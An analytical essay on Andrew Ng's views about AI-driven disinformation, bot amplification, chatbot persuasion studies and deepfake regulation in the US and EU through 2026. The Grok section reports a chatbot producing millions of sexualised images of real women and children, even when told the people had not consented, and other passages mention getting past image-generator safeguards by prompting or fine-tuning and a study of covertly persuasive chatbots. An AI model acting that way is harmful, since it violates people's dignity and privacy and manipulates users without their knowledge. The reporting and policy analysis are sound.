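Some labelling is now compulsory. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to add machine-readable marks to their output, and organisations that deploy such systems to disclose deepfakes. These rules also cover open-source systems. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the starting date, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. California's AI Transparency Act, amended in 2025 to start in the same month, applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one and provide a free detection tool. The California law does not cover text, so it would not apply to the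 marketing copy in Ng's example.

### The amplification effect

On 6 November 2024, the day after Donald Trump won the presidential election, Ng wrote in *Social Media Bots and the Amplification Effect* that generative AI had probably not been the main method of manipulation in the campaign. A bigger influence "might have been" the amplification effect, in which fake engagement by bots leads a platform's recommendation algorithm to show a post to more real people.

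Bots can spread an opinion without writing anything. Their operator finds a post that expresses it, perhaps one that a real person wrote sincerely, and has the bots like and share it. The algorithm counts this as genuine interest and recommends the post more widely, and some of the real people who see it share it with their followers. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a platform shows each new post to 1,000 people and promotes it to another 100,000 if at least 50 accounts respond. If 1 percent of viewers respond, the post gets 10 responses and isn't promoted. With 60 bots added, it passes the threshold, and the wider audience supplies about 1,000 real responses. The bots then account for less than 6 percent of the total.

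Ng concluded that "the bottleneck to disinformation is not creating it but disseminating it". Anyone can write a misleading post, but finding a large audience for it is hard. He therefore blamed platforms' AI, which he considered too weak to screen out fake engagement, while others blamed generative AI for being too powerful.

Ng offered the bots' role in the election as a conjecture and gave no count of the bots or the posts they had promoted. He cited a Washington Post report that Republicans' posts on X, formerly Twitter, went viral more than Democrats' posts, but said it was hard to know whether bots had boosted either side without X's internal data. His diagnosis also overlooks the platforms' motives. A platform that makes advertising money from engagement may not look very hard for fake engagement, however good its AI is.

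Whether a filter is too weak also depends on the bots it has to catch. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write their posts, and that replied to and shared each other's content. Software for detecting machine-written text could not tell these accounts from human ones, although their coordinated behaviour distinguished them. Language models may therefore also make misinformation easier to spread, by making the bots that amplify it look more human.

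### What happened in 2024

Simon and Altay (2025) give the best support for Ng's bottleneck argument in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review of the evidence on generative AI and elections. Like Ng, they call getting misinformation seen a bottleneck, because attention is scarce and misinformation has no effect unless people see it. They add that the internet was full of low-quality content before generative AI, and much of it went unnoticed.

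Their survey of the 2023 and 2024 elections found little AI-generated deception. In India, researchers examined 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages and found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, confirmed 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election, and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. In South Africa and the United States, most misleading material was of older kinds, such as pictures taken out of context. These counts leave out any fakes that nobody recognised, but they would have to have missed many to change the overall finding.

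Slovakia is the best-known apparent exception. Two days before its 2023 vote, a fake recording went viral that suggested the pro-European candidate was committing electoral fraud. A pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay think that distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian sentiment probably explain both the recording's success and the result. The recording's effect remains unknown because there is no way to tell how the vote would have gone without it.

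The review gives less support to Ng's suspicion of bots. Simon and Altay assign a larger role to politicians and the mainstream media, and argue that people who consume misinformation mostly go looking for it. They cite an experiment that showed 1.7 million American voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. A post that bots push into someone's feed probably has even less effect, so the difficulty of persuading people would limit the damage from amplification as well as from deepfakes.

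Some people who spread fakes in 2024 did not need bots, because they already had an audience or could contact voters directly. Partnership on AI's *What Role Did AI Play in the 2024 U.S. Election?* (2024) reports that Trump posted AI-generated images on his own platform that falsely showed Taylor Swift and her fans supporting him. Before the New Hampshire primary, voters received phone calls imitating President Biden's voice and urging them not to vote. The calls did not pass through any recommendation algorithm.

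### Chatbots as persuaders

Unlike a social media post, a chatbot can answer objections, and several large experiments suggest that this matters. In one set, published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied thousands of voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a conversation of about six minutes moved Americans' support for Trump or Kamala Harris by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, so the effect in an ordinary campaign is unclear.

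A companion study in *Science*, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that supplying a lot of information mattered more than telling a good story or tailoring the message to the individual, and that the most persuasive bots also supplied the most misinformation. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) notes that earlier experiments had shifted attitudes by 10 percentage points or more, and also finds sizeable effects on political behaviour.

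However, other forms of persuasion can work as well as chatbots. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) tested persuasion on immigration, transgender rights or the minimum wage by randomly assigning 5,267 people to a chatbot, a 30-to-60-second campaign video or a placebo. The chatbot was no more persuasive than the video. The video did slightly better on one of the two combined measures, and it took far less of the viewer's time.

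All these experiments paid people for their attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built their own chatbot service, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single openly persuasive conversation.

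The eight-week stealth campaign shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues estimate that if the policy were on a ballot, the open conversation would move the vote by 21 percentage points and the stealth campaign would move it by 1, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Part of the reason was low exposure. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. By the end, 40 percent still hadn't had one. But low exposure doesn't explain all of it, and passing remarks evidently have much less effect than arguments. If the effect fell entirely on the 60 percent who were exposed, it would average 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations, still only a sixth of the effect of the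 open conversation.

This supports Ng's position, because even a company that controls the chatbot struggles to deliver the message. But generative AI is already good at persuading people who will talk to it about politics, so if more people had such conversations, its persuasiveness would matter more and Ng's position could fail.

### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Such totals are rough. The Wesleyan Media Project, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), found AI ads by following news reports, looking for disclaimers and watching for deepfakes, and said its count in May was surely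 too low. In October, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. No federal law governs the use of AI in elections.

An advertiser can pay to get past Ng's bottleneck without having to fool an algorithm. But ad spending measures how hard campaigns tried to reach voters, and nobody has yet shown how many votes the ads changed.

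Two foreign operations that autumn found other ways to spread falsehoods. OpenAI reported in October that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to place almost 100 fabricated news stories, credited to seven imaginary reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Ahmed reports that the text was good enough for legitimate outlets to publish, so the quality of the writing helped the stories reach those outlets' existing readers.

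The other operation targeted James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. On 20 October, the day after early voting began, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused him of misconduct. Independent researchers traced it to a Russia-linked group. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation to people who asked about it. The chatbots had little else to draw on because reliable reports did not yet exist.

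Ng's 2024 letter did not consider this kind of AI as a channel for misinformation, and for now its reach is fairly limited. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which only 8 percent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. That figure may understate exposure, because Google shows AI Overviews to people who are only running a search. Chatbots also make mistakes that Russia did not cause. Bode and Groome describe an audit in which answers about when, where and how to vote were right about 92 to 95 percent of the time, and less often in Spanish than in English.

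### Rules that grow with reach

Ng admitted in 2024 that he knew of no easy technical or legislative way to combat bots, but he wanted platforms to let outsiders look for bots. He had already argued in his 2023 Senate statement that the rules for an AI application should be stricter the more people it reaches and the more dangerous it is. A social media company with 100 million users can spread far more disinformation than a message board with 100, and it can afford more compliance work. He compared this to American workplace-safety rules, which impose more requirements on large employers than on small ones.

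Ng wanted government agencies, academics and journalists to be able to obtain relevant data on the largest platforms. Companies do not always know what their own systems are doing. He said YouTube tuned its recommendations for engagement for years while its employees were mostly unaware that this amplified hateful content.

In the invented example of the post with 60 bots, someone who saw only the final total would find 1,070 responses, nearly all from real people. A researcher who also had the time of each response and the history of each account could see that 60 of the first 70 came from accounts that regularly act together, and that the platform promoted the post right afterwards. Ng said companies could release such information without compromising individual users' privacy. That is easy with totals, but the evidence of coordination is in the records of individual accounts, so the researchers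 would need vetting and secure access.

Even full access to the largest platforms would not cover phone calls like those in New Hampshire, or encrypted messages, which the platforms themselves can't read. Data on who saw a post does not show whether it changed anyone's mind. A study that takes a year may explain an election, but its findings would come too late to protect it.

Ng endorsed the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act as "a good step". Under the version senators introduced in June 2023, researchers would propose studies to the National Science Foundation, and platforms would have to supply the data for approved studies, with privacy safeguards. Platforms would also have to publish information about advertisements, widely seen posts and their recommendation algorithms, which journalists could use. The bill covered social media, and Ng wanted to extend it to any company that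 delivers content to a large audience. That looks like a sensible addition after the Talarico episode, since the law could then apply to chatbots.

The bill lapsed without a vote when that Congress ended in January 2025. The EU has gone further with its Digital Services Act, which obliges platforms with more than 45 million users there to give data to vetted researchers. During the 2024 American campaign, each company decided how much access to allow. IDJC's *Final 2024 Report* (2024), from a journalism and democracy institute at Syracuse University, could track political advertising on Meta's platforms because Meta let approved organisations see the data. The report could not track such advertising on TikTok, Google, YouTube or Snapchat.

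## Deepfakes and the case for regulating uses of AI, from 2024

The transparency rules Ng wanted for large platforms would apply to companies that deliver content to the public, but not to someone who only builds an AI model. All his legal remedies follow the same principle, that governments should regulate applications of AI (products or uses with a particular purpose) and not the technology (the general-purpose models beneath them).

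Ng explained this to the Senate using the example of Nikola Tesla's alternating-current motor. The motor is a technology, while blenders and electric cars that contain it are applications. Nobody can foresee everything people will do with motors, but a regulator can work out how a blender might hurt someone. Ng wanted medical devices and self-driving cars to be safe, and loan-underwriting software to be fair. In each case, a regulator can define a good result and check for it.

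Ng used the motor analogy again to criticise a White House executive order that used the amount of computation that went into a model as a measure of its risk. He granted that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but said either could drive the machinery in a bioweapons laboratory. Size is therefore a crude measure of risk, but regulators may still have reason to consider what a model can do. In 2026 Ng himself was concerned about Mythos's hacking skill, regardless of what product anyone built on it.

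### Fake reviews and the DEFIANCE Act

In an August 2024 letter, *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology*, Ng gave his main reason for the principle, which is that the builder of a general-purpose model cannot control how others use it, especially if the builder has published the weights. He praised two measures that hold users responsible instead.

Ng approved of a ban on fake product reviews by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, because it targeted the deception and not the makers of the models. Websites used to spot fake reviews by their similar wording, but AI can word the same praise differently each time. Ng did not know how a model could distinguish a customer who wants help with an honest review from a spammer who wants a fake one. Both might type the same request, and the model cannot check whether the person has used the product.

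The other was the DEFIANCE Act, a bill against nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, which the Senate had just passed unanimously. Ng called this use of AI disgusting and noted that underage girls were among the victims. He liked that the bill would treat offenders alike whether they used an advanced image generator or drew the picture pixel by pixel in Microsoft Paint.

The House of Representatives never voted on that version. The Senate passed a new one on 13 January 2026, and the U.S. Senate's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2025) largely fits Ng's description. It covers fakes made with AI, other software or any other "technological means", so a fake made in Paint would count, provided a reasonable person could not tell it from a real picture. Labelling the image as fake is no defence. The person shown could sue anyone who knowingly made or held the image in order to share it, knowingly shared it, or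 knowingly asked for and received it. The defendant must have known that the person did not consent, or recklessly ignored whether they did. Someone who made an image with no plan to share it would be liable only if they also knew, or recklessly ignored, that it had harmed the person or was likely to.

A victim who won could recover $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The victim could instead claim actual damages, including the defendant's profits. Victims would have ten years to sue from when they discovered the violation or turned 18, whichever was later.

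Under the bill, the victim has to sue, though Ng's wording, that it "imposes civil penalties", makes it sound as if an official would enforce it. The victim therefore has to find out whom to sue. According to the bill's own findings, victims may be unable to determine who created an image. Aikey (2026), in a law review article that supports the bill, treats the creators' anonymity as an unsolved problem.

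The text also does not limit liability to users. A victim may sue "any person" who knowingly produced a forgery, and AI companies have no exemption. But if a company's software answers requests automatically, the victim would have to persuade a court that the company knowingly produced that image.

In November 2026 the DEFIANCE Act was stuck in the House, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). In *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, the digital-rights group Fight for the Future agrees with Ng that the bill is a model for AI legislation, and warns that its supporters will have to start again if the House doesn't vote before its December break.

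### Should developers be liable too?

Six months before Ng's letter, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen and many others signed an open letter called "Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain". They wanted criminal penalties for people who knowingly create harmful deepfakes or help them spread, and Ng would probably not have objected to that. But they also wanted to make developers liable if their safeguards are "too easily circumvented", as quoted in Silicon UK's *Open Letter Urges AI Deepfake Regulation*.

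In *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain*, the campaign group ControlAI says a developer would have to show that it took reasonable steps to stop its system from making sexual or fraudulent fakes, that users can't easily get round those steps, and that the training data contains no illegal material. ControlAI compares this to child abuse material and malware, where society expects everyone in the supply chain to take precautions.

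The best argument for this approach is that offenders can stay anonymous. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that victims identify and successfully sue one offender in a thousand. The average offender can then expect to lose $150, and a teenager with no money may not worry about even that. A safeguard in a popular image generator works against all thousand, including those nobody will ever trace.

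The burden would fall mostly on open-weights models. Ng pointed out that users can often defeat an image generator's safeguards with clever prompts or, if the weights are public, by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further on new examples). Anyone with a copy can do this in private, and the developer cannot recall the copies. If a court regarded fine-tuning as easy, hardly anyone could publish an image model without legal risk, and artists and researchers who use such models lawfully would lose them too. In *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation* (2025), Ng compared California's SB 1047, a vetoed bill on the safety of frontier models, to holding a hammer's maker liable for how someone uses it.

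The open letter also defined deepfakes very broadly, as "non-consensual or grossly misleading" voices, images and videos that a reasonable person would mistake for real, according to The Decoder's *AI researchers' open letter demands action on deepfakes before they destroy democracy*. Developers would struggle to recognise the misleading kind, for the reason Ng gave about reviews. The same cloned voice might be used to narrate an audiobook or to trick someone's grandmother into sending money.

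Sexual images are an easier case because a request to undress the woman in a photograph makes the user's purpose plain, and a generator that always refused such requests would lose few legitimate uses. So Ng's argument about reviews doesn't apply well to the deepfakes he most wanted to ban. By the open letter's figures, pornography made up 98 percent of deepfake videos online, which suggests that a much narrower liability rule would still have covered most of them.

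### Grok

At the end of 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women and girls. Grok usually refused to make nudes, but it would show people in bikinis or lingerie and in provocative poses, and it posted the results on X.

The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41 percent of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that also counted images of men and children, classed 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applied to all 4.6 million images Grok had made, that share gives a total of about 3 million over 11 days.

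The centre also estimated that 23,000 of the images sexualised children. That figure is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. There is more uncertainty about how many of the 3 million sexualised images had victims because, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, the centre did not assess whether the people shown had consented.

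The United States already had a law against some of this, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had signed in May 2025. People who knowingly publish intimate images of an adult without consent, including deepfakes, face up to two years in prison, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Unanimous Senate Vote*. Social media companies must remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. The law punishes a harmful use and doesn't regulate model makers, much as Ng recommends.

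The 48-hour removal duty was little help in January 2026 because it was not yet in force. Congress had given platforms a year to set up the removal process. Even a working process would have been slow. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the rate at 190 a minute, and at that pace Grok would have made about 547,000 more images in the 48 hours allowed for a single request. Many of the images would also have fallen outside the law. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an unsigned news report in The Batch, notes that lawyers typically take "intimate", the law's term, to mean nude. The DEFIANCE Act would leave much the same gap, because it builds on a federal definition that requires nudity or sexual acts.

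Governments pressured the company instead. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and India ordered X to review Grok's technology and governance. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 12 January, and it was still open in October. X first restricted image editing to paying users. On 14 January it announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit images to show real people in revealing clothing for any user. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still did so.

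Ng spares developers because they cannot control what other people do with their models. xAI could control what people did with Grok on X, because it was running the model itself, and it changed what Grok would do there within weeks. Unlike a hammer's maker, who does not know what the buyer will hit, xAI received each request and carried it out. Reuters found that Grok went on making sexualised images even when users said that the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), so uncertainty about consent was not the obstacle.

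Ng's definitions make it hard to tell whether Grok is an application or a technology. He told the Senate that a model is technology while it sits in a company's data centre and the public can't use it, and that it becomes an application when engineers build it into software for a particular purpose. Grok is open to the public but has no particular purpose. However, Ng's proposal to regulate applications by their reach extended to companies that run AI chatbots, so he evidently counted chatbots as applications. It seems most sensible to treat Aurora, the image generator inside Grok, as the technology, and the chatbot that takes requests and posts pictures on X as the application. On this reading, a government can require safeguards in Grok without abandoning Ng's principle or making someone liable merely for publishing a model like Aurora.

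Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reaches a similar view under European law. She found that Grok comes in three variants and is either part of X's service or a system related to it, so X should have assessed its risks. X did not mention Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. The European Commission is still investigating.

A hosted service can also make it easier to pursue users, since the company sees the requests and may know whose account sent them. xAI has sued a Grok user over child abuse material, and the case revealed that the company had made more than 73,000 reports to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children in 2026, according to the Riverfront Times. When a model runs on a private computer, nobody keeps such records of requests, users are hardest to identify, and the developer's safeguards are easiest to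 remove.

Ng does not appear to have written a letter about Grok. The Batch's staff ended their report with a comment supporting a ban on using "AI or non-AI tools" to make sexualised images of identifiable people without consent. This resembles Ng's remark about Microsoft Paint, although "sexualised" covers more than the nudity and sexual acts in the DEFIANCE Act.

The European Union went further in making companies responsible. On 2 December 2026 it began applying a ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or child abuse material. A provider breaks the law if making such material is the system's purpose, or if it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide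 turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

This is close to what the open letter asked for, but the foreseeability test applies only if users can get the images without "significant technical modification" of the system. The ban might therefore not cover an open-weights model that makes them only after a user has retrained it, which would address much of Ng's objection. Most pictures of adults in bikinis would also be allowed, since the ban on images of adults covers intimate parts and sexually explicit activities.

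A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but the people who run such sites may prove as hard to reach as anonymous users, and a fine based on turnover threatens them less than it threatens a company like xAI, which has a business to lose.

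### What preemption would do to state deepfake laws

Every American state now has some kind of deepfake law, according to the Riverfront Times. Ng has nevertheless backed two plans for preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

The House passed the first of these in May 2025 as part of President Trump's budget bill. It would have barred states from enforcing laws "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years, according to *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade*. Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium after opponents argued that it undermined consumer protection.

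Ng was disappointed that a proposed ten-year pause on state AI laws failed. In his July 2025 letter, he argued that lobbyists find it easiest to push through anti-competitive rules while a technology is new and poorly understood, and that a pause would have given regulators time to learn. He also worried that businesses would struggle to follow a patchwork of state laws. Yet in the same letter he gave a ban on non-consensual deepfake pornography as an example of good regulation. He conceded that ten years for all AI laws was perhaps "a step too far" and suggested a pause of about two years, for only the most problematic proposals.

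The House text exempted provisions that carry criminal penalties, so Virginia, where sharing sexual deepfakes is a crime, could have continued to prosecute. California's 2019 law, which lets victims sue, would have been less secure, because a court might have decided that a law about altered images regulated AI systems and not only the people who used them. California's AI Transparency Act would almost certainly have been suspended, because it requires the providers of large AI generators to mark their output. Yet that law combines two ideas that Ng had favoured, watermarks and stricter rules for companies with more users.

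The moratorium also covered automated decision systems, so it would have suspended laws on biased lending and hiring software, such as the one Colorado passed in 2024. Ng had told the Senate that he wanted underwriting software to be fair. He was sorry that the moratorium failed, but the plan did not follow his own distinction between regulating applications and regulating technology, because it would have suspended laws on both.

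The White House's March 2026 framework comes closer to it. Ng wrote in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that states would keep control of zoning, their own use of AI and the enforcement of general consumer-protection laws, while federal rules would override state limits on AI development. An online tracker, *Trump Admin Releases National AI Framework on March 20, 2026* (2026), lists child safety and fraud prevention among the areas left to the states.

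State laws against sexual deepfakes of children therefore look safe. Laws that punish people for making or sharing such images of adults probably are too, if they apply regardless of the tool used. A state law requiring image generators to refuse these requests would be at greater risk, at least where the victims are adults, because Congress might treat it as a limit on AI development. Of these laws, it would have applied most directly to Grok. The framework only makes recommendations, as ZwillGen's *White House AI Policy Framework* (2026) points out, so the outcome depends on what Congress writes.

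The DEFIANCE Act, which Ng held up as a model, would instead leave existing state laws in place and let states pass new ones that protect victims at least as well. Federal law currently lets people sue over real intimate images but gives them no equivalent right over fakes. If Congress overrode state laws before passing the DEFIANCE Act, some victims could lose their right to sue under state law and have no federal right to replace it.
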